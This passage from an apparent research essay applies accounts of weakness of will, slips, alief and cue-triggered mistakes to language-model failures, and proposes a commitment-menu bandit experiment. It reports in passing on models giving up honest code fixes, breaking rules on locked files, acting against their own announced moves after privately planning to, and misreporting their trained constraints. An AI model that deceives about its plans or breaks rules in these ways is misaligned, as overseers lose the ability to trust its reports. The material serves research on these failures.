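In *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), Richard Holton argued that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, and that this is different from akrasia. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to resist desires they expect to have later.

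Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, then decides at a party that one cigarette would be fine. While smoking it, he thinks smoking is the best thing to do, so he isn't akratic. But he is weak-willed, because the craving that changed his mind is the one he had resolved to resist. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a change of mind must also be unreasonable to count as weakness of will. Someone who drops a plan to run because of a broken ankle is not weak-willed.

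Holton also claimed that this is what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", and that defining it as acting against one's best judgment is a philosopher's invention. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and Joshua May call that claim rash. But the two ideas are still distinct, and Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses people who show strength of will in acting against their best judgment. GPT-5 might have done something similar when it kept filling a net after a better one appeared, but only if it had judged that it should switch.

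An agent can't give up a resolution that it no longer has. In the button game, Gemma wrote that it would explore the untried buttons later. But the sample prompt carries forward only the choices and payoffs, so Gemma may have had no record of that intention at the next step. If so, it had to decide from scratch, and could put off exploring again without breaking any resolution it could see.

If this correctly describes a model's failure, the model's text should show it forming a resolution and then reconsidering it under pressure. Changing one's mind while still deliberating is not weakness of will, so the grid agent's six or so switches before settling on a move don't qualify.

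Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' coding experiments come closer to temptation, because raising "task badness" in Qwen's activations made it give up on honest fixes sooner. A person who resolved to work honestly and gave up after repeated failures would behave in much the same way, but so would an agent that made no resolution and tried the honest approach first.

### Slips

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and used them to outline a theory of how intentions lead to actions.

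In this theory, an intention activates a set of schemas, which are organised pieces of knowledge that control parts of a skilled action. Each schema normally runs when its conditions are met, but a highly active one can run when they are only partly met. Norman gives the example of driving from his university to a fish store. The route is almost the same as his usual way home, so he needs only one extra schema, for the turn to the store. If that schema isn't active enough when he reaches the turn, he continues along the familiar route and arrives home without any fish.

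He calls this a capture error, because a familiar sequence takes over from a similar but less familiar one. In another case, someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King".

The driver wanted fish the whole time. In *Slips* (2013), the philosopher Santiago Amaya argues that such cases are exceptions to the common view that intentional actions reveal what people prefer. *Out of Habit*, also by Amaya, gives the example of someone who writes the wrong year on a check in early January. That person acts intentionally but doesn't want last year's date there. Likewise, a model may press red without preferring it, even for a moment.

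Norman excludes errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems from slips. By that definition, Haiku's misapplied rule and Gemma's decision to explore later are not slips, because both models erred while deciding what to do. The term better fits the rare cases in which a model states a clear conclusion and then outputs something else.

Capture errors should favour acts that are frequent or recent. The smallest Gemma model's copying fits this, but the researchers seem to have tested the model before it wrote any reasoning, so its copying didn't depart from any stated intention.

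People also often notice their slips, because they can compare what happened with what they meant to do. The larger Gemma model acted greedily after correct reasoning in an average of 29 of 50 steps per game, even though the history showed each time that some buttons were still untried. If a person made the same slip 29 times, we would look for another explanation. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gemma's prompt may have kept no record of what it had meant to do, but it had worked out the scores again each time.

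### Responses that conflict with belief

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) describes travelling to a committee meeting without her wallet and borrowing cash from a friend there. She searched her bag for the wallet so that she could put the money away. She hadn't forgotten where it was, because she was explaining as she searched that she didn't have it.

She proposes that such behaviour comes from a mental state she calls an alief, a cluster of associations that something in the situation activates. An alief typically links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Handling a lot of cash activated her routine of reaching for her wallet, regardless of where she believed it was.

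Gendler's strongest evidence is an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then themselves labelled one as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, although they knew the bottle contained sugar. She concludes that an alief can depend on wording. "Not poison" and "safe to consume" can produce very different responses, even in someone who is thinking about the fact that they mean the same thing.

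A model with something like an alief should therefore respond strongly to names and wording, and only weakly to correct information. Gendler thinks people can replace old associations by forming new ones, so further experience should change the model's response.

Some of the bandit results fit this explanation. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model tried more of the buttons when they had numbers instead of colours. Telling it that untried buttons come first reportedly made little difference, whereas further training made the smallest Gemma model explore more. Other results fit less well. Wang's stricter instruction halved the number of times Haiku misapplied the poker rule, and numbering may have helped Gemma only by making it easier to spot which buttons it hadn't tried.

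A language model probably can't have an alief in Gendler's full sense, since she describes it as a state in the brain of a conscious subject. Without the consciousness and the feeling, an alief is only an association between a cue and a response. That is close to what "trained habit" already means, so calling it an alief would explain little.

The idea is disputed even for people. *Alief or belief?* (Albahari, 2013) calls it controversial and notes that others explain the same behaviour by what people believe. Gendler's wider evidence also includes an experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, a result that other researchers later failed to reproduce. The poison-label experiment doesn't depend on that result.

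Another view is that the agent never fully held the belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws on Gilbert Ryle's idea that a belief is a set of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate carefully and warn others. On this view, a NetHack agent that says rotten food is dangerous and then eats it has only part of the belief, so its correct answer is not enough to show that it knew better.

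### Mistakes triggered by a cue

Bernheim and Rangel argue in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) that addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake. Their economic model assumes that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger this mistake, and that addicts understand the problem and try to manage it.

According to *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of the 2004 paper, a cue can put someone into a "hot" mode in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. An earlier draft by Bernheim and Rangel (2002), *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, explains that the cue makes the brain represent the decision incompletely, without changing the person's underlying preferences.

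A person like this would still want commitment. Suppose they value an evening without the drug at 10 and an evening with it at 4. If they keep the drug at home, there is a 50% chance that a cue will make them take it, so the evening is worth 7 on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4). Without the drug in the house, the evening would be worth 10, so they would give up as much as 3 to have it removed.

Avoiding the cue would also help. If staying away from a certain bar cut the chance of a mistake to 10%, the evening would be worth 9.4 even with the drug still at home (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4).

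This person ranks the drug-free evening first and is worse off when the drug is available, which meets the first and third conditions for temptation. But the second condition fails, because no rival ranking ever puts the drug first. Asking for fewer options doesn't prove temptation in a person or a model, because the agent may only expect to make mistakes.

The difference also affects whose interests commitment serves. Strotz saw no neutral way to weigh an earlier self's wishes against a later self's. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory, the person has only one set of preferences, so preventing the mistake makes that person better off.

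The smallest Gemma model behaved somewhat like the addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's theory. A history full of green presses acted as a cue to press green, and each new press would add another row to the history, so past behaviour could strengthen the cue, much as past drug use does in the theory. But the addicts also foresee their mistakes and try to avoid the cues, and the bandit studies did not test whether a model would do that.

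### An inference the model never made

The simplest explanation is that the model never had a complete plan to go against. It may write that untried buttons have infinite scores and that it should press the button with the highest score, but never conclude that it should press the untried yellow button now.

Lewis Carroll described a similar problem in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if the earlier ones are true, the conclusion must be true too, but the Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Schmied and colleagues may have run into the same difficulty when they told Gemma that actions with infinite scores always come first. This was another correct premise, which Gemma still had to apply.

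If failed inference explains the gap, giving a model more facts should help less than giving it the conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments with locked files fit this prediction well. A correct table of the locks reduced Qwen3-8B's rule-breaking much less than the model's own reasoning did.

GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes also fits this explanation, because the model began to alternate with its partner only when it had to write down a prediction before each choice.

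Failed inferences could produce mostly greedy errors like Gemma's, even though one might expect them to produce errors of every kind. A model still has to output something when it hasn't worked out what to do, and its training may favour a familiar action. Similarly, a person who can't finish a calculation will often guess a round number, without preferring round numbers to correct ones. On this account, the model doesn't follow the right rule because it hasn't made the necessary inference, and its training leads it to the greedy action instead.

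A stronger objection is that the tendency may interfere with the inference itself. After writing down the scores, Gemma argued that green's score was high enough to justify another try. If a pull towards familiar rewards produced that argument, the case is closer to Davidson's akrasia, in which the agent reaches a conclusion from only some of its reasons. The printed text doesn't show whether a pull did so, because a model could write the same sentence after losing track of which score was highest.

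### When the stated reasoning is wrong

All these explanations treat the departure as some kind of error. But in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that acting against one's best judgment can be more rational than following it. In one of her examples, Emily believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She has good reasons to leave, such as a poor fit between the work and her talents. She notices them and they make her unhappy, but she ignores them when she thinks about her career. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself irrational. Arpaly thinks quitting was the more rational choice, because Emily was responding to good reasons that her deliberation had left out.

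Haiku might have been in a similar position in some poker hands. The rule ignored the number of opponents, which matters in poker, so Haiku could have been responding to that number when it called instead of raising as the rule required.

A good outcome isn't enough to make a choice rational, as the bandit results show. The larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB in the short twenty-button games, so skipping buttons can be wise when there is little time to use what they reveal. But the largest model also left its skipped buttons untried when the game lasted 100 steps, so it probably didn't skip them because the game was short. Emily's choice was rational because it responded to her reasons, and no one has shown that Gemma's choices respond to reasons in a similar way.

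*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes a related argument about belief. An agent is epistemically akratic if it holds a belief that it thinks its evidence doesn't justify. In one example, an agent examines some software and correctly reasons that it has a security flaw. A highly reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without finding any particular mistake. The agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified but keeps believing it.

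Agolli shows that whether such an agent should give up the conclusion depends on what other information it has, even though the evaluator's warnings are usually right. He imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in the other 100. The agent gains 1 point for keeping a conclusion based on sound reasoning, loses 1 for keeping one based on defective reasoning, and gets 0 for giving one up.

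Now suppose the agent also has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. These are the results of three policies:

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

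The signal has to be very good, because defective cases outnumber sound ones nine to one. In general, keeping a conclusion when the signal is present beats giving it up if

P(signal | sound) / P(signal | defective) > (1 − π)w / (πv)

π is the share of warned conclusions that are sound, v is the gain from keeping a sound one, and w is the loss from keeping a defective one. In the example, the signal is 19 times as likely in a sound case as in a defective one, which is above the threshold of 9.

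### How a reliable judge can usually be wrong when it matters

In Agolli's example, the part of the agent that assesses its conclusions can't use the signal. It has a different piece of evidence, such as a fallible check of the reasoning, and approves a conclusion only when that check is favourable. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
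|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Give up | Approve |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Give up | Reject |

The agent's self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the agent keeps a conclusion despite a negative self-assessment in only 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. If the agent always followed its self-assessment, the score would fall from 50 to 37.

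The self-assessment does so badly in these cases because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is present mostly when the reasoning was sound. The disagreements therefore contain a large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. Its accuracy over all 1,000 cases is a poor guide to whether it should overrule the agent in these 101.

The agent's doubts are still useful. Suppose verifying a conclusion before reporting it takes 0.2 points off the agent's score. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points (57 − 44), while verifying them first would earn 36.8 (57 − 20.2). The 39 conclusions that both the signal and the self-assessment support are better reported unchecked. The best policy is therefore to verify the disputed conclusions rather than discard them.

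Other agents should defer to their self-assessments. Agolli describes an agent that concludes an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This agent and the one that found the security flaw both hold conclusions that conflict with their self-assessments, so we can't tell from the conflict alone which one is right.

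Agolli's example shows only that such an agent is possible. He chose the numbers himself, and no current system is known to fit the description, though he cites evidence for parts of it. In one test by Orgad and colleagues, a classifier reading a model's activations detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will change an answer after contrary advice. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Neither showed that a signal of sound reasoning can guide what a model keeps after a credible warning even though the model can't use that signal when it assesses itself.

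He also warns against calling a model akratic just because it gives conflicting answers to two prompts. To count as a belief, a conclusion should guide the agent's further reasoning and actions. The same problem applies to the NetHack quiz, since an answer given in a separate conversation may not have influenced play.

### What carries over from belief to action

Agolli's point about disagreements applies to actions too. Forcing a model to follow its written plan changes only the decisions where it would have acted differently, so it helps only if the plan is better in those cases, however good the plans are overall. In ten-button bandits, regret fell when the researchers made Gemma try every button, which suggests that its scores were a better guide than its habits. In poker, Wang didn't record whether Haiku won or lost chips by departing from the rule, so we can't tell whether the rule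 or Haiku's actual play was better.

Closer agreement between reasoning and action therefore isn't always an improvement. Dai and colleagues' training raised their poker model's agreement score, and its play improved too. But a model could get the same score by keeping a bad habit and learning to write reasons for it.

Agolli doesn't extend his defence of keeping a doubtful belief to acting on it. He thinks an agent's doubts can deserve more weight in deciding what to do than in deciding what to believe, especially if the action can't be undone. If acting on a defective conclusion lost the agent 3 points instead of 1, the threshold in his formula would rise from 9 to 27, above the signal's 19. An agent that followed the signal would then score −40 (95 − 3 × 45), and would do better to give up every conclusion that received a warning.

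## What experiment would tell a tempted model from one that slips?

The most direct test would let a model give up some reward to have the greedy option removed before it plays, then compare the amount it gives up with how it plays when the option remains. No published study appears to have offered a language model that choice. The amount alone would do little to distinguish temptation from slips, because an agent that expects to slip has the same reason to want the option removed as one that expects to give in.

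### Agents that foresee their lapses

Economists call an agent sophisticated if it correctly predicts its own later choices, and naive, like Strotz's spendthrifts, if it doesn't. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes how a naive agent sometimes gives up partway through a task with several stages, while a sophisticated agent never does because it can tell beforehand whether it will finish.

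Even people who ask for commitment may misjudge how much they need. In the savings experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plan and default penalty, and 55% defaulted, possibly because they picked penalties that were too low.

A model that turns down a chance to restrict its later choices could be free of temptation, or it could be tempted but not expect to give in. To tell which, we need to know how well models predict their own behavior.

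### What models know about their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, then ran the prompts separately to check the predictions. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after fine-tuning on its own behaviour.

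The trained models also predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 70B was correct about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some access to itself that others lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and a model is most similar to itself.

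The advantage disappeared in the cases most like a lapse. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would drop an answer when asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%). The models also failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. They would probably also fail to predict a button press that follows several hundred words of reasoning.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports more discouraging results. Across nine evaluations, models predicted how often they would, for example, cave in to pushback or break a policy. The predictions barely correlated with the measured rates (r = 0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Models also put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below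 the rate they gave for a generic agent. Frontier models' predictions were not detectably better.

Training can even make a model describe its own behavior less accurately. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for reporting those constraints from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A model could likewise fail to report a habit it learned in training. It seems safest to assume that a model is naive about its lapses unless someone shows it a record of them.

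### The nearest experiments

The closest existing result is in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which gave models $100 to play a slot machine. Players lost 10% of each bet on average, so the best move was to stop at once. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it first picked, and in 85% when it could pick a new stake every round under the same $70 cap.

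The model did much better with fewer later choices. But the researchers imposed the restriction and never asked whether the model would choose it. A large fixed stake may also end some games by itself, since a player who loses $70 of $100 can't bet $70 again.

Lee and colleagues also asked models to set their own profit goals. The models raised the target during play in about half of those games, compared with 11–17% of games without the instruction. A goal that the agent can revise is only a plan, and announcements don't commit the agent either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan, announce a move and then act. In the most deceptive conditions, when a model broke its announcement, its private plan already included doing so more than 90% of the time.

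Some experiments let models choose their own rules, but not to test for temptation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models playing a public goods game chose between a group that could punish members and one that couldn't. A player may join the first group to get others to contribute. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which agents limit their own actions before they play. This can benefit them because it changes what the other players do. A test for temptation should therefore have only one player.

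### Why wanting commitment proves little

People take up commitment contracts for reasons that have little to do with temptation or cue-triggered mistakes. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts for gym attendance in an experiment with 1,248 people. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, and telling people about time inconsistency lowered demand for the contracts.

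Others are too pessimistic about their self-control. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) let people pay to remove tempting YouTube videos from a tedious online task. The removal took effect only some of the time, so Ek and Samahita could compare what people offered with what the videos actually cost them, and they found that a significant share had offered too much.

Language models are trained on text full of advice about willpower, such as not keeping biscuits in the house, and can repeat it without having anything to resist. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran a version of the marshmallow test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that gave 1 point for eating early and 2 for waiting to the end. The model ate early in 24.1% of 19,200 runs. The odds of eating in any given minute were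 66 times higher when the prompt described the agent as a child instead of an adult. When the prompt mentioned neither an age nor a liking for sweets, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

That looks more like playing a character than being tempted. A model that asks for the marshmallow to be taken away could also be playing a character.

### Better signs

Raising the value of the planned act should make an agent less likely to give in to temptation, but no less likely to slip. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner stops giving in once the salad is valuable enough, whereas Norman's driver misses his turn however much he wants fish. The experimenter has to leave the other payoffs unchanged, because doubling all of them might double the temptation too. Even then, higher stakes may make an agent check its work, which would also prevent slips.

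Another sign is whether the agent stands by the act. Someone who slips usually disowns the act on noticing it, while someone who gives in to temptation may keep wanting the burger until it is gone. Asking a model whether it meant to press red would invite the kind of flattering answer that Blandfort and Pawar found. A better test is to let the model take back the press without penalty, since that choice has consequences. The offer has to follow correct presses too, or it would hint that the press was wrong.

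Another useful test changes how to get the tempting option, whereas the outcome-devaluation test changes what its reward is worth. If getting red now takes an extra command, an agent that wants red will use the command, but an agent that only has a habit of writing "red" after "ACTION=" has no reason to.

The most distinctive sign of temptation is an option that the agent resists but would still give something up to remove. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for this sign in 120 people who were paid to do a dull attention task. They could give up part of their pay to read a sensational story written by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a choice during the task.

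Half the time, subjects got the open choice regardless of how they had ranked the options. This let Toussaert observe people who wanted the story removed but still had to choose whether to read it. Between 23% and 36% of subjects ranked having no story above the open choice, and the open choice above getting the story for certain. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, and only one of those who faced the choice read the story, compared with over 20% of the other subjects who faced it.

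The predictions help rule out the possibility that subjects are like Dekel and Lipman's diner, who gives in at random but ranks the menus the same way. Only 2.5% of them ranked the menus like someone who expects always to give in. About a third ranked the open choice first. A taste for flexibility explains this ranking, which violates set betweenness.

### A proposed bandit experiment

The following design adapts Toussaert's method to a language model. It is a proposal, and its predictions are untested.

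The game has three buttons and ten presses. Red has always given 5 points and blue has always given 1. Yellow is untried, and under the rules it gives either 10 points every time or nothing every time, with equal chances. Yellow stays in the game only if the agent presses it first.

An agent that starts with yellow earns 100 points if yellow gives a reward. If it doesn't, the agent switches to red and earns 45, so the average is 72.5. Starting with red earns 50, so a lapse to red loses 22.5 points on average. Starting with blue earns at most 46. Menus restrict only the first press, because removing red for the whole game would also remove the agent's fallback.

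1. **Measure the lapses.** The model plays a few hundred open games with varied payoffs, colours and button orders. The prompt includes a log of earlier presses, mostly red, to set off any habit. The model writes the expected total for each first press, states its decision on a separate line, and then presses.
2. **Ask for a prediction.** In a new conversation without the log, the model estimates how often it will press red first. A second version asks about AI agents in general. Half the runs include the model's actual record from step 1.
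3. **Sell the menus.** The model chooses between "yellow only" at a price and "yellow or red" for free, with prices from 0 to 30 points. It can also pay to keep red. Each price gets its own conversation, because repeating a question can change the answer.
4. **Carry out some of the choices.** In half the games the program gives the model the open menu whatever it chose. In the rest, it picks one of the priced choices at random and enforces it.
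5. **Play, with variations.** In some games yellow's possible payoff doubles to 20, which raises the cost of a lapse from 22.5 to 72.5. In others, red needs an extra command, or the program offers to undo the first press for free.

For an agent that understands the game and knows its own lapse rate, the highest price worth paying is

price = lapse rate × 22.5 + cost of resisting

An agent that slips in 40% of games should give up at most 9 points. If it gives up 15 after seeing its record, then by the formula, slips don't explain the extra 6. An agent that never presses red should give up nothing unless resisting makes it worse off.

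### Controls

Several controls check whether the price reflects temptation. In one, the model can pay to remove blue from a menu of yellow and blue. Blue, like the plain rice in the lunch example, should tempt nobody, so paying as much to remove it would suggest another motive. In another, the model can pay to remove yellow. If it buys that restriction too, it resembles the gym-goers who signed up for both contracts.

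The experiment should measure demand for flexibility separately from demand for commitment. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), an experiment on people's privacy choices, did this and found that 10% paid to commit in advance and 14.4% paid to keep their options open. In the bandit version, pressing yellow could incur a 40-point fee in half the games, and the agent would learn whether the fee applies only after choosing its menu. Red is the better first press whenever the fee applies, so the open menu is worth 61.25 points on average and "yellow only" is worth 52.5. Even an agent that lapses in 40% of the games without a fee should keep red on its menu, because the open menu is still worth 56.75 points to it.

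The wording must be plain, with no mention of impulses or self-control. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt stressed pleasure rather than function. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested how defaults and suggestions affect models and found that models often respond differently from people, so neither menu should be the default.

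The order of the menus matters too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) swapped the positions of options and found that position decided none of the choices when one option was plainly better, 14% when there was a trade-off and 42% when the options were equally good. The experiment therefore has to present each pair of menus in both orders. Even then, a price near the point of indifference is not very reliable.

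### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Pays to remove | First press in the open game | Yellow's prize doubles | Free undo after red | Red needs a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly self-control | Red, though it expects to resist | Yellow | Still yellow | Seldom arises | Ignores it |
| Overwhelming temptation | Red, for up to 22.5, if it foresees giving in | Red | Yellow, if the prize now outweighs the pull | Declines | Uses it |
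| Slip | Red, in line with its lapse rate, if it foresees slips | Yellow, sometimes red | Little change | Accepts | Seldom uses it |
| Failed inference | Nothing | Often red | Little change | Declines | Uses it if it concluded "red" |
| Random error | Red and blue about equally, if it foresees errors | Yellow, sometimes red or blue | Little change | Accepts | Seldom uses it |

A naive agent that always gives in behaves much like one that fails to draw the inference, since both press red, decline the undo and spend nothing. The prompt can separate them by stating that starting with yellow averages 72.5 points and starting with red averages 50. An agent that had only failed to draw the inference should then start with yellow, while a tempted agent should still press red in at least some games. The added line should give only the numbers, because an instruction to press yellow could change either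 agent's behaviour.

The best evidence for temptation would be a model that presses yellow in every open game, predicts that it will, and still pays to remove red but not blue. It should also pay more when red's pull is stronger. In Toussaert's experiment, the people who expected to resist paid more for commitment the more curious they were about the story. We could test this in the model by stating in the menu prompt how many earlier presses of red the log will contain. If the model paid the same amount whatever that number was, it would look more like it was repeating advice it had learned.

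A refusal to pay is harder to interpret. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard tests did not consistently predict how models played three games about shared resources and risks. The menu choice and the button press may likewise reflect different tendencies. The paper's method estimates what a model values together with its discounting, short-sighted planning, tendency to repeat itself and random lapses. Applying a similar method to the open games would show how many of the red presses require a preference for red to explain them.
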